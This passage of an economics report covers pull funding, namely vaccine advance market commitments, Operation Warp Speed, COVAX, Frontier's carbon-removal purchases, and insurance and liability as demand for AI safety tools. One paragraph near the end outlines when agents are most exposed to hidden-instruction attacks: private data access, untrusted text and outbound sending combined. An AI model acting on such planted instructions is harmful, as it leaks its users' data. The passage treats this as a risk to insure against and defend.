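Part of the gap arises because, as the vaccine suppresses the strains it covers, other strains spread and cause some disease. Chen and colleagues account for this, and for the weaker protection of unvaccinated children where few others are vaccinated. Gavi and the Gates Foundation paid for the study, so its low figures do not reflect a hostile sponsor.

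The vaccine also looks less cost-effective in this study, at about $850 for each year of healthy life gained, compared with the earlier estimate of $83 that Kremer and colleagues used. The two figures are for different countries and are in different kinds of dollars, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

These estimates all measure the vaccine's effect. Some children would have received the vaccine without an AMC, so the AMC's effect must be smaller.

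### Bargaining after the factory is built

The case for an advance market commitment (AMC) rests on the hold-up problem. In the model by Kremer and colleagues, a donor buys vaccine for a poor country from a single supplier. The donor first announces any commitment, then the supplier builds a factory, and then the two bargain over price and quantity. The supplier pays for the whole factory but keeps only a fixed share of the joint gain.

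Let *c* be the cost of making a dose, *κ* the cost of the factory capacity for that dose, and *β* the supplier's share of the gains. *P*(*Q*) is the value to the donor of the last dose when the supplier makes *Q* doses a year. If the donor owned the factory, it would expand until

*P*(*Q*) = *c* + *κ*.

An independent supplier with no commitment stops earlier, at

*P*(*Q*) = *c* + *κ*/*β*.

Suppose a dose costs $1 to make and needs $1 of capacity, and the supplier keeps a quarter of the gains. The donor values the first dose at $10, and the value falls by $1 for every 20 million doses a year. (These numbers are invented.)

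A donor with its own factory would make 160 million doses a year, because the last dose would then be worth the $2 it costs ($1 for production and $1 for capacity). The independent supplier stops at 100 million. The last dose is then worth $5, which is $4 more than its production cost, and the supplier's quarter of that $4 just covers the capacity. The next 20 million doses are worth between $4 and $5 each and cost $2 each, but the supplier would lose money on them.

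The problem gets worse as the supplier's share shrinks. A supplier that expected to keep only a tenth of the gains would treat each dollar of capacity as if it cost $10, and in this example it would build nothing.

### Why the rule for sharing the fund matters

A large fund does not necessarily lead to a larger factory. Suppose donors set aside $1.5 billion and pay an extra $3 a dose until the money runs out. A supplier that makes 100 million doses a year will collect it all in five years, and one that makes 50 million will take ten. If the unspent money earns interest, the subsidy is worth the same to both suppliers, so the fund gives them no reason to build the bigger factory.

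The original plan for the pneumococcal AMC had this weakness. The economists who advised on it, including Kremer, Levin and Snyder, recommended making each company's share of the money proportional to the supply it promised.

In the invented example, the donor's best plan of this kind adds the equivalent of $1.40 to every dose, and the supplier expands to 128 million doses. The last dose is worth $3.60. Subtracting the $1 production cost and adding the $1.40 leaves $4 for the two sides to divide, and the supplier's quarter again pays for the capacity.

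The model also includes an all-or-nothing contract, which pays only if the supplier provides the full 160 million doses. After paying for capacity, the supplier would earn $62.5 million a year from the smaller factory but only $40 million from the larger one. The contract has to make up the $22.5 million difference. Since the supplier keeps only a quarter of the fund when it bargains, the fund must be worth $90 million a year.

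| Arrangement | Doses a year | Size of fund, at 10% interest |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 100m | None |
| Extra payment per dose until the fund runs out | 100m | Any size, with no effect |
| Fund shared according to promised supply | 128m | $1.8bn |
| Payment only for the full amount | 160m | $0.9bn |

The all-or-nothing contract delivers the most vaccine with half the money, but the donor has to know roughly the supplier's costs. The advisers on the pneumococcal AMC interviewed people in the industry and hired consultants but still could not narrow down the cost of a dose. If the donor guesses too low, the supplier refuses the contract. If it guesses too high, the supplier makes a large profit that critics can call a giveaway, as they did in this case.

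### Products that do not exist yet

For a vaccine years from completion, the donor has to persuade a company to do the research as well as build the factory. A simple fund can do this, even though it doesn't make the factory any larger.

In the example, the supplier's profits of $62.5 million a year are worth $625 million today, so it would not enter the market if it first had to spend $800 million on research. A simple fund of $700 million would make entry worthwhile, because the supplier's quarter of the fund would cover the $175 million shortfall. It would then build the same 100-million-dose factory as before.

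That calculation assumes the research will succeed. If the chance of success were one in five, the supplier would need a reward worth $4 billion, and the fund would have to grow to $13.5 billion. The donors would pay nothing if the research failed, but few could set aside so much money for so long. Donors faced this difficulty with malaria when they were choosing their first target.

A product that is far from being developed is also harder to describe in a contract. A company might meet the written standard with a vaccine that nobody wants, perhaps because it is awkward to store or has unpleasant side effects. The donor may not be a reliable judge, because its money is locked in the fund. In the model, the donor and the supplier can both gain by trading a useless vaccine and splitting the money this releases.

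A small payment from the country keeps donors from paying for a useless vaccine. A health ministry that must spend its own money, even 20 cents a dose, has a reason to refuse such a vaccine, and its refusal stops the donors' payment too. Kremer and colleagues call this a "kill switch". The switch mattered less for the pneumococcal vaccine, because trials had already shown how well that vaccine worked.

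Supporting a vaccine years before it is ready can be cheaper in one respect, because neither the company nor the donor yet knows what production will cost. A company with a nearly finished vaccine knows its own costs better than the donor does and can use that knowledge to get a higher price.

Politics usually favours products that are nearly finished. Kremer and colleagues point out that a company with a product close to market has a strong reason to lobby for a commitment, and that politicians want results before they leave office. They suggest launching several commitments together, some for quick results and others for distant goals.

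### Why a low offer can cost more than a high one

A donor that offers too much wastes some money, but offering too little may produce no vaccine. In an appendix to their review, Kremer and colleagues compare these mistakes by asking whether the pneumococcal AMC should have capped the price at $2.00 instead of $3.50.

They estimate that each dose gave about 23 days of healthy life on average. By WHO's standard, a programme in these countries was highly cost-effective if it gained a year of healthy life for about $1,640 or less. At that rate, the $1.50 saved on a dose would buy eight hours of healthy life through another health programme. The lower price would therefore have been a mistake if it carried more than a 1.5% risk that the companies would refuse to supply the vaccine.

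This result depends on what else donors could do with the money. If they knew of a programme that gained a year of healthy life for $150, the $1.50 would buy more than three and a half days of healthy life, and they could accept a 25% risk of refusal. They could also accept more risk if the vaccine does less good than Kremer and colleagues assumed, as a later study by Chen and colleagues suggests.

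The same reasoning applies to the 20 cents charged to the country. Kremer and colleagues calculate that dropping this charge would have been worthwhile if it increased use of the vaccine by 5%, even with the $150 programme as the alternative. India did not start using the vaccine until 2017, and then only in five states. They estimate that full Indian participation could have increased immunisations by 53%. But making the vaccine free would have removed the kill switch, which is a reason to keep a charge for products whose value is less certain.

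### Médecins Sans Frontières' criticism of the price

MSF argues that the donors paid GSK and Pfizer more than they needed to. The companies did not disclose their costs, and MSF says the scheme's designers lacked the information and expertise to negotiate well. The price fell by only about 15% over a decade, and the vaccine remained one of the most expensive that Gavi supported. Countries lose Gavi's help as they grow richer, and may then struggle to pay for the vaccine. MSF also criticises the scheme for doing nothing to help manufacturers in developing countries learn how to make the vaccine.

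The Serum Institute's price of $2.00 supports part of this criticism, since it shows that a company could make the vaccine cheaply. But the Serum Institute entered the market ten years later, with a product that was cheaper to make and had received substantial push funding. Its price does not prove that Pfizer or GSK would have accepted $2.00 in 2010.

A company may also refuse a price that covers its costs, because if it sells cheaply to poor countries, richer ones may demand the same terms. Around 2019, lower-income countries in the Americas were paying at least $12 a dose, and the US government was paying $137. Still, Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the two companies would probably have supplied the vaccine for less than $3.50, because both kept supplying it when the price fell to $2.90.

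MSF recommends that donors ask for cost information before they agree on a price, which would reduce the risk of overpaying without weakening the commitment. Its proposal to renegotiate the existing contracts is more dangerous. The companies had already built their factories, so demanding a lower price then would be a form of hold-up and would make other companies less likely to trust donors' next promise.

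Competition did little to lower prices while the AMC was open. According to Gavi, the likely reasons were the Serum Institute's late arrival and the design of the top-ups, which rewarded companies for the volume they supplied, not for low prices. Countries may now save money by using fewer doses. According to Secure PCV's *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026), WHO endorsed a schedule of two doses instead of three in September 2025, after a review found that two worked as well. The new schedule also shows that demand can change during a contract that lasts ten years or more.

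The AMC also did not make the vaccine self-supporting. Gavi planned to spend $1 billion on it between 2026 and 2030, but *Strong progress in lower-income countries underscores need for sustained investment in immunisation* (Gavi, 2026) reported in July that donors had not fully funded Gavi's work for those years.

### The comparison with rotavirus vaccine

To estimate how much the AMC sped up vaccination, Kremer and colleagues compared the vaccine it covered with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Gavi supported purchases of both over a similar period, but the rotavirus vaccine had no AMC.

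For each year after a vaccine's first use, they divided the share of children who received it in Gavi's 73 countries by the share worldwide. Gavi's countries caught up with the world almost five years sooner with pneumococcal vaccine than with rotavirus vaccine. At the slower pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received pneumococcal vaccine, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost. Shortages of rotavirus vaccine were also worse, which suggests that its manufacturers expanded more slowly.

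Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no valid way to tell what would have happened without the AMC. Outside reviewers of their paper were mostly positive but urged caution about cause and effect. One repeated the calculation with other vaccines, which had spread even more slowly than rotavirus vaccine, so the result does not depend on comparing against an unusually slow vaccine. The same reviewer warned that the estimate of health gains relied on old data, and that the toll from pneumococcus had been falling for two decades before the AMC. Another asked for further tests with different comparisons.

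The main problem with comparing vaccines is that pneumococcal vaccine had advantages besides the AMC, and adding more vaccines to the comparison cannot solve this. WHO had strongly recommended it before the AMC began, and a separate programme was already preparing countries to introduce it. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* found that it had spread faster than two earlier vaccines but could not attribute this to the AMC alone.

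Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), the final evaluation by an independent team, gives the most detailed account of what the AMC changed. (The title means "pilot market guarantee for the pneumococcal conjugate vaccine".) The team interviewed 71 experts and reached different conclusions about research, supply and demand:

- **Research:** The team found no evidence that the AMC had accelerated the development of new vaccines. The Serum Institute's product arrived five years later than planned. However, the AMC did encourage GSK and Pfizer to develop four-dose vials, which made the vaccine cheaper and easier to supply.
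- **Supply:** Yearly supply to Gavi's countries rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to 150 million in 2017. GSK and Pfizer invested about $500 million in production, but they had planned at least some of this before the AMC began.
- **Demand:** Gavi had decided to offer the vaccine in 2006, before donors made their pledge. Few national officials knew about the AMC, and they chose the vaccine mainly because pneumococcus was killing so many children. The team still thought that the AMC had probably sped up its introduction.

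The larger supply was not always enough. MSF reports shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine in 23 countries. It blames early forecasts that underestimated demand, because GSK and Pfizer built only enough capacity to meet their contracts. The independent team, however, found that over the life of the scheme Gavi and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, repeatedly overestimated demand, and the manufacturers had to pay to store unsold vaccine. Manufacturers still face market risk under a promised price if the buyer cannot predict how much it will need.

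The AMC paid out or committed about $1.3 billion in top-ups. If it caused the whole difference between the two vaccines, it sped up protection for 67 million infants at about $20 each, on top of the ordinary price. If it caused a tenth of the difference, the cost was nearly $200 per infant. Kremer and colleagues argue that the vaccine is so valuable that even a small chance of speeding it up would have justified the AMC. That argument is weaker if Chen and colleagues are right about the number of deaths prevented, but supply did increase, and the AMC probably contributed.

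### Operation Warp Speed

The Covid-19 pandemic led governments to promise much larger sums for vaccines that did not yet exist. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, chose particular companies, as Project BioShield had, and promised to buy their vaccines before trials were complete. The six main agreements of 2020 were worth almost $11 billion.

| Supplier | Value of first US agreements | Did it receive US development money? | First US authorisation |
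|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | $1.95bn | No | December 2020 |
| Moderna | $2.5bn | Yes | December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | $1.5bn | Yes | February 2021 |
| Novavax | $1.6bn | Yes | July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | Up to $1.2bn | Yes | None |
| Sanofi and GSK | Up to $2.1bn | Yes | None |

In July 2020, Pfizer agreed to supply 100 million doses at $19.50 each, and the government would pay only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Pfizer still had to complete its main trial and expand production. The vaccine received emergency authorisation less than five months later. Kremer and colleagues compare the deal to the all-or-nothing contract in their model, which gives a supplier the strongest reason to build enough capacity.

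Pfizer's success shows that a purchase order can be enough for a large company. Pfizer had revenue of more than $40 billion a year and could pay for its own trials. But its partner, BioNTech, received development money from the German government, so the vaccine did have some push funding.

Unlike Pfizer, Moderna had never brought a product to market. VaxGen hadn't either when it won its anthrax contract. But the American government gave Moderna about $955 million for development and another $1.5 billion for the first 100 million doses, so the government covered much of the technical risk as well as the market risk. Moderna's vaccine received authorisation a week after Pfizer's.

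The failures were expensive but not surprising. Sanofi and GSK had to reformulate their vaccine after it produced a weak immune response in older people, and AstraZeneca's never received American authorisation. Manufacturing problems delayed Novavax's vaccine until most American adults had received another one. Regulators later restricted Johnson & Johnson's vaccine because of rare blood clots. Emergent BioSolutions, the main supplier of anthrax vaccine, ruined up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine by mixing up ingredients at its Baltimore factory.

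The government could absorb these losses because it supported six candidates. Fewer than 2 million courses would repay the whole $11 billion at Snyder's estimate of about $6,000 in benefits per course. VaxGen's failure did more damage to BioShield because there was no other new anthrax vaccine to take the place of VaxGen's.

The programme is less useful as a test of whether a company needs a purchase commitment before it will invest. In 2020 governments around the world wanted a Covid-19 vaccine, and Pfizer might well have developed one without the American order. The order probably had more effect on how early Pfizer expanded production and who received the first doses. A company that makes a tool for a rare or distant danger cannot count on such strong demand.

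### COVAX

Gavi, WHO and their partners set up COVAX in 2020 to supply Covid-19 vaccines to countries at every income level. Part of it, the COVAX AMC, used donations to buy vaccines for poorer countries. Gavi initially sought $2 billion and planned to guarantee manufacturers a certain volume of sales before regulators approved their vaccines.

Despite its name, the COVAX AMC differed from the pneumococcal scheme. Gavi notes that the COVAX AMC made separate deals with manufacturers instead of offering the same terms to every company that met the standard. Countries also did not choose their vaccine, since WHO's rules determined how COVAX would divide the doses. This made demand more predictable for manufacturers, because vaccines were so scarce that almost every dose COVAX could buy would be used.

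Scarcity also put COVAX at a disadvantage. The pneumococcal AMC attracted suppliers to customers they might otherwise have neglected, but Covid-19 vaccine makers had more orders than they could fill. Rich countries signed large contracts while COVAX was still raising money. COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which was making AstraZeneca's vaccine, and India restricted exports in March 2021 as its own epidemic grew. COVAX had hoped to supply 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not deliver its billionth until January 2022.

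COVAX eventually delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries before it closed at the end of 2023. Rich countries with more doses than they needed donated many of these. Gavi's *2025 Annual Progress Report* estimates that COVAX prevented more than 2.7 million deaths in the countries its AMC covered. Earlier deliveries would probably have prevented more, but COVAX would have needed enough money in the first months of the pandemic to pay for its own factory capacity, ideally in several countries so that one export ban could not stop most of its supply.

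## Frontier: companies that commit to buy carbon removal

Companies can make purchase commitments too. In April 2022, Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey pledged $925 million to buy carbon removal, according to ESG Today's *Carbon Removal Buyers Group Frontier Announces First $53 Million Offtake Agreement*. Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it. The companies called their scheme Frontier and modelled it on the pneumococcal AMC. Many of its suppliers are young companies that rely on venture capital, and their work benefits people worldwide who pay nothing for it. This makes them more like AI safety startups than Pfizer or Emergent were.

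### Why carbon removal has almost no natural buyer

Carbon removal has no particular user who needs it, as a patient needs an antibiotic, because a ton of carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it enters the air. Suppose removing a ton prevents $200 of damage worldwide. A company that would suffer a thousandth of all climate damage would gain 20 cents from paying to remove that ton, far less than any supplier charges.

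Some carbon removal methods also benefit local customers. Vaulted Deep, a Houston company, disposes of sewage sludge and manure by pumping them underground, and crushed rock can make farm soil less acidic. But suppliers of both still need someone to pay for the carbon removal itself.

Most of the demand for carbon removal comes from companies that have promised to reach net zero, which means removing as much greenhouse gas as they emit. Johnstone, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary demand for Carbon Dioxide Removal*, show that these companies have much cheaper options than direct air capture, which uses machines to pull carbon dioxide out of the air. In 2025, credits from forestry projects sold for an average of $17 a ton, against $593 for direct air capture. Trees can burn and release their carbon, but that may not matter to a company that mainly wants to announce that it has met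 its target.

### How Frontier chooses and pays suppliers

Each Frontier member decides how much to spend every year. Frontier, which Stripe owns, pools the money and finds suppliers. *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* lists Frontier's criteria, including storage for more than 1,000 years, a path to costing less than $100 a ton, and room to grow to half a billion tons a year. Frontier aims to create new supply rather than compete for existing supply. It does not buy biochar, a charcoal made from plant waste, which made up 80% of the long-lasting removal that the industry delivered in 2025.

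Frontier's *Apply* describes two kinds of purchase:

| | Prepurchase | Offtake |
|---|---|---|
| Usual size | $250,000 to $1.5 million | $10 million to $50 million |
| When Frontier's buyers pay | Before the supplier removes any carbon | When the supplier delivers, at a price agreed in advance |
| What the supplier must show | Laboratory results | A working pilot, preferably with some verified tons |
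| Who bears the loss if the method fails | The buyers | The supplier and its investors |

A prepurchase is close to a grant, while an offtake is a pull mechanism. NULIFE, a Canadian company that turns food and farm waste into oil and stores it in salt caverns, has had both. Frontier's buyers became its first customers with a prepurchase in 2024. By December 2025, NULIFE had delivered more than half of that order, and Frontier (2025) announced an offtake worth $44.2 million for 122,000 tons between 2026 and 2030. This combination resembles that of BARDA and BioShield.

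Buyers also need proof that the carbon has been removed, since they receive nothing they can inspect. When Frontier launched, no independent registry certified permanent carbon removal, so the industry had to develop measurement rules after buyers had already offered money. Frontier now approves the organisations that verify and issue tons of carbon removal. It asks them for evidence of expertise, a track record and a plan in case they become insolvent, according to its *Approved issuers and protocols for offtake*.

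Some kinds of carbon removal are harder to measure than others. Vaulted Deep weighs the carbon in the waste it injects and subtracts the emissions from its trucks and machinery. A company that spreads crushed rock on fields has to take soil samples and estimate how much carbon dioxide the rock has absorbed as it slowly breaks down. Where the measurement is uncertain, Frontier counts fewer tons than the supplier estimates.

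Frontier calls itself an AMC, but unlike the pneumococcal scheme, it chooses which qualifying suppliers get contracts and negotiates each price separately. Its offtake agreements therefore work more like BioShield's guaranteed procurement. A startup without a contract has no guarantee that Frontier will choose it later or still have money to spend.

### What the buyers have pledged and received

Four more companies joined in April 2023 and pledged another $100 million. On June 17, 2026, Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) announced a second round from buyers including Stripe, Google, Shopify and Anthropic. Frontier now puts its total at $1.8 billion, although these two sums and the original pledges add up to $1.94 billion. Meta is no longer listed as a member, which may explain the difference. If so, it shows a weakness of voluntary pledges,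 since a company can leave before it has spent the money.

By October 2026, Frontier's buyers had contracted to pay $679 million for 1,835,427 tons of carbon removal and had received 91,837 tons (5.0%), according to Frontier's *Progress*. The average price is about $370 a ton, but Stockholm Exergi, which is adding carbon capture to a heating plant, will receive about $270, and the direct air capture company Phlair will receive about $650.

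Much of the other 95% is undelivered because it isn't due yet. Frontier's *Writing*, a dated list of its announcements, shows that the contracts with Exergi, Phlair and two other suppliers require no deliveries before 2027. Those four cover nearly 350,000 tons. Many of the rest run until 2028 or 2030, and a supplier that has to build a plant first will deliver most of its tons near the end of its contract. About 70% of deliveries so far have come since November 2025.

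Frontier (2026) told its buyers in January that many suppliers had delivered late or fallen short in 2025. It blamed slow verification, equipment that performed worse at larger scale, and long waits for underground storage. It had expected such problems, and it pointed out that suppliers had begun building enough capacity in 2025 to remove another 1.4 million tons a year, though that depends on the new plants working.

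### A supplier that delivered and two that fell behind

Vaulted Deep has delivered far more than any other supplier. It grew out of a waste management company that already had the technology and some permitted wells, so it faced little technical risk. Frontier's buyers ordered 1,666 tons in September 2023 and had received all of them by May 2024. That month, Frontier (2024) announced a $58.3 million offtake agreement for 152,480 tons by the end of 2027.

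Vaulted's chief executive, Julia Reichelstein, told Latitude Media in *Is Frontier succeeding in creating demand for carbon removal* that the price let the company operate its inherited wells, which were relatively expensive to run, while it planned cheaper ones. The contract also gives Frontier's buyers an option to buy more tons from later projects at lower prices.

By September 2026, Vaulted had delivered 56,051 tons to Frontier's buyers, at least three-fifths of all the carbon removal they had received. But even Vaulted is probably late. It planned to deliver 18,321 tons to Frontier in 2024 but delivered about 12,000 that year for all its customers combined. It must deliver about 98,000 more tons to Frontier's buyers by the end of 2027.

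Charm Industrial, which heats crop waste to make an oil and injects the oil underground, looked just as promising when it signed Frontier's first offtake agreement in May 2023. Frontier reported at the time that Charm led the market, having removed 6,160 tons in pilot projects. The contract is worth $52.9 million for 112,003 tons between 2024 and 2030. By September 2026, Frontier's *Our portfolio* listed only 128 tons as delivered. To fulfill the contract, Charm would have to deliver more than 25,000 tons a year for the remaining four years.

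CarbonCapture Inc. has had more serious trouble. In November 2023 it agreed to use direct air capture to remove 45,500 tons by 2028 for $20 million. It then gave up its large project in Wyoming because data centres were competing for the clean electricity it needed, as ESG Today reported in *Growing Competition for Clean Energy from Data Centers Drives CarbonCapture to Pause*. It later moved a smaller project from Arizona to Canada, where it expected steadier government support, according to Bloomberg's *Carbon Capture Startup Moves Project From Arizona to Canada* (2025). That plant can capture 2,000 tons a year, so it would need almost 23 years to fill Frontier's order.

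CarbonCapture and Heirloom, another direct air capture company that signed at the same time, no longer appear on Frontier's list of suppliers. The tons on that list, plus one contract signed in October, add up exactly to the dashboard's total, so the dashboard doesn't count every contract Frontier has signed. It leaves out the roughly 72,000 tons that the two companies had promised. Including them would reduce the delivered share only slightly, to 4.8%.

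Frontier's buyers owe nothing for offtake tons that never arrive, and they have dozens of other suppliers.

### Whether private investment followed

Under an offtake agreement, buyers pay only once the carbon is removed, so a startup still has to persuade investors or lenders to fund its plant. The contract is supposed to make that easier.

Frontier's *Annual update 2024* (2025) reports that its suppliers raised more than $400 million in equity in 2024, more than the $279 million in offtakes that Frontier arranged that year. But $230 million of the equity went to Heirloom and CarbonCapture, the two companies now missing from the list. ESG News reports a $34 million loan to Terradot, which spreads crushed rock on farmland in Brazil and has a $27 million contract with Frontier.

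It is hard to tell how much of this money Frontier attracted. There is some direct evidence:

- Reichelstein said that the first small order helped Vaulted raise $8 million. She valued Frontier's thorough checks more than the order itself, because they reassured other people.
- Frontier's buyers were the first customers for 26 of the 33 companies that had received prepurchases by the end of 2024.
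- In an anonymous survey of Frontier's suppliers, 97% of founders said that it had sped up their company's progress.
- Two-thirds of the founders in the latest group of prepurchases said Frontier's launch had influenced their decision to start a carbon removal company.

The last finding is the most interesting, because an AMC is meant to bring in companies that would not otherwise exist. However, founders have good reason to speak well of a major customer, even anonymously. Frontier also picks the companies it considers most promising, and investors would probably have liked many of them anyway. Some had other large customers, such as CarbonCapture, which also sold to Microsoft and Amazon. Frontier says it is "too early to say definitively" whether its approach is working.

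Frontier's purchases alone seem unable to sustain investment in carbon removal. Frontier arranged $254 million in offtakes in 2025, nearly as much as the year before, but equity funding for the industry fell. Carbon removal companies of all kinds raised $75 million in the last quarter of 2025 and $59 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to DecarbonFuse's *Carbon removal posts record Q1 in 2026*. Investors seem to have cared more about who would buy after Frontier than about Frontier's own orders.

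### A market that depends on Microsoft

Frontier is the second-largest buyer of long-lasting carbon removal after Microsoft, which has contracted for about 20 times as much. *Durable CDR Market Update* (Rink, 2026) calculates that Microsoft accounted for 78.5% of all disclosed purchases by April 2026. That month, Microsoft staff told some developers that the company was pausing its purchases, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026). One of Bloomberg's sources said the reason was financial.

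Microsoft could pause its purchases because nothing required it to buy more. A purchase that mainly benefits strangers is easy to postpone when a company wants to save money. There are few other buyers to make up for the loss of one, and software companies accounted for 87% of the tons contracted in 2024 and 2025. A downturn in that industry could make several of them cut back at once.

Rink finds some encouragement in the rest of the market. Purchases by everyone except Microsoft and Frontier grew by an average of 151% a year between 2021 and 2025. These buyers also received 90% of the tons delivered, although they had signed for only 17% of the tons purchased. But their purchases started from a low base, and buyers told Rink's organisation that they often lacked a business case for buying. Johnstone and colleagues conclude that voluntary demand is probably too small to expand the industry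 meaningfully.

Frontier largely agrees, writing in June 2026 that the "major question now is whether demand will materialize" on the scale required. Its own $1.8 billion can't provide that demand. At the current average price, it would buy fewer than 5 million tons in total, while Frontier estimates that the world will need to remove 5 to 10 billion tons every year by 2050. Even at $100 a ton, removing that much would cost at least $500 billion a year.

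### A path to government demand

Frontier will therefore spend its new money differently. It plans about 10 to 15 large bets, with contracts lasting eight to ten years. Each deal must come with a plausible account of how public policy will pay for the supplier's tons once Frontier's contract ends. Frontier expects that demand to take three forms:

- **Carbon markets:** A government that makes polluters pay for their emissions could let them buy removals to cover whatever they cannot cut.
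- **Industrial rules:** A government could require wastewater plants to treat their water with limestone, which also absorbs carbon dioxide.
- **Public spending:** A government could buy removals itself or subsidise them through tax credits.

Later demand also affects the price today. Suppose a plant costs $100 million to build, removes 100,000 tons a year and costs another $100 a ton to run. If its only customer leaves after ten years, it must charge $200 a ton to break even, ignoring interest. If it can sell for 25 years, $140 is enough.

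Denmark, Sweden, Japan and several other countries have passed laws that create some demand for carbon removal. But Rink doubts that policy will replace Microsoft's purchases in the next few years, so Frontier still wants more companies to join. It describes corporate buying as a temporary way to keep suppliers in business while governments act.

The condition could also steer money towards the wrong methods. Frontier thinks two of the least proven methods, grinding up rock to absorb carbon dioxide and adding alkaline minerals to the sea, might be very cheap and work at a very large scale. Existing policies more often support direct air capture or methods that use plant waste. Frontier plans to keep making small purchases and research grants for new ideas, which should help, but the big contracts will go where a government seems likely to pay. If that government decides not to pay, a supplier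 could reach the end of its contract with a working facility and no customers.

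## Insurance, liability and legal duties as sources of demand

Frontier hopes that governments will eventually create demand for carbon removal, partly by changing what companies must do. Courts, insurers and lawmakers can also create customers for AI safety tools without promising to buy anything. A company may buy a tool because victims could otherwise sue it, because its insurer requires it, or because a law mandates a test.

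### From a lawsuit to a sale

Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm done to others, turns a harmful spillover into a cost for whoever caused it. In an earlier example, a monitor was worth $100,000 a year to a bank and $250,000 to the bank and its customers together. If the monitor cost $150,000, the bank would not buy it. But if the customers could recover all their losses in court, the monitor would be worth the full $250,000 to the bank, so the bank would buy it.

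The cost of an AI failure often falls on a company that can do little to prevent it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think-tank report from 2026, explains that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Other developers offer similar terms, which usually protect customers against copyright claims but not against claims over injury, discrimination or fraud. A hospital whose chatbot gives dangerous advice may therefore bear most of the cost of a fault in the model that it can't fix, although it can buy a filter.

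Injured people can still try to sue the developer directly. The cumulative number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Authors can point to a particular book that a company copied, but someone harmed by a faked video or a computer break-in may never learn which model the culprit used.

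The EU has done little to make this easier. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. A revised law on defective products now covers software, but the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini argues that it keeps the limits that made the original largely ineffective.

### How insurance changes the incentive

The bank can also insure itself against lawsuits. If it pays a flat premium and the insurer covers every claim, the bank gains nothing from the $150,000 monitor, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) finds the same problem in a formal model, where an AI provider with full insurance and no liability of its own spends too little on safety.

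The insurer can restore the incentive by charging less for safer practice. If the monitor prevents $250,000 a year in expected claims, the insurer could take $200,000 off the premium of any bank that installs one. The insurer would come out $50,000 ahead, and so would the bank after paying for the monitor. The insurer could also refuse to cover banks without a monitor, or make them pay the first part of each claim. But it has to be able to tell whether the monitor works, because a bank that only has to show it owns one will buy the cheapest.

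An insurer may have a reason to pay for a public good. In the earlier PHP example, a $300,000 audit would have saved each of 100,000 small shops $250 a year, so no shop would commission it. An insurer that covered the losses of 2,000 of those shops would save $500,000 in the first year, more than the price of the audit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a fire-resistant roof, which also protects the neighbours and so benefits a company that insures much of the street.

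The audit would also reduce claims for rival insurers, who could offer lower premiums because they hadn't paid for it. Trout and colleagues say insurers have a similar problem with their own tools. Shared accident records and common technical standards would help the whole industry, so each company prefers to let others pay for them. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents and would benefit from such standards.

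### Who insures AI in 2026

Most insurance for AI losses is "silent", meaning it comes from older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. An insurer that has not priced the risk is unlikely to ask about safeguards.

Insurers are now removing some of this cover. Three standard exclusions for business liability policies became available in January 2026. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI, and the other two each exclude part of that (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

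CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers have filed to use AI exclusions, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of these requests. Approval gives insurers the option to exclude AI, but AIG has said it has no current plans to do so. W. R. Berkley's wording is much broader than the standard forms. It excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover over an accusation alone. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

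Insurance exclusions have a mixed effect on demand for safety tools. A company without cover bears its own losses, which gives it more reason to prevent them. But it loses the advice an insurer could have given on which tools to buy, and it may decide not to use AI at all.

A small group of insurers sells cover specifically for AI, and they rely on different checks:

- Munich Re has sold a guarantee of AI performance since 2018. It agrees a target, such as an error rate, and pays if the system misses it. It evaluated one mortgage-screening tool itself before insuring it.
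- AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover. Customers must meet its own safety standard, AIUC-1, and outside testers check them every quarter. The voice company ElevenLabs became a policyholder in February 2026.
- Beazley asks customers a set of questions about how they manage AI.

AIUC's terms create the most direct demand for evaluators, because a customer has to keep paying for tests to stay insured. A questionnaire creates much less demand, since the customer can fill it in without buying anything.

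*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations and claimed to offer cover in 53% of those. The true share is probably lower, because the study counted advertised cover rather than contract wording. An industry analysis cited by CSIS found that ordinary corporate policies excluded AI risks in 90 of 112 combinations. The specialist market is growing, but most companies still depend on ordinary policies.

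An agent is most exposed to attacks that use hidden instructions if it can read private data, read text from strangers and send information out. Leung and colleagues also found that none of the products seemed to price that combination directly, which matters for the hypothetical detector of hidden instructions. A company that made its agent safer by removing one of these abilities might therefore get no discount.

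### What cyber insurance achieved in 20 years

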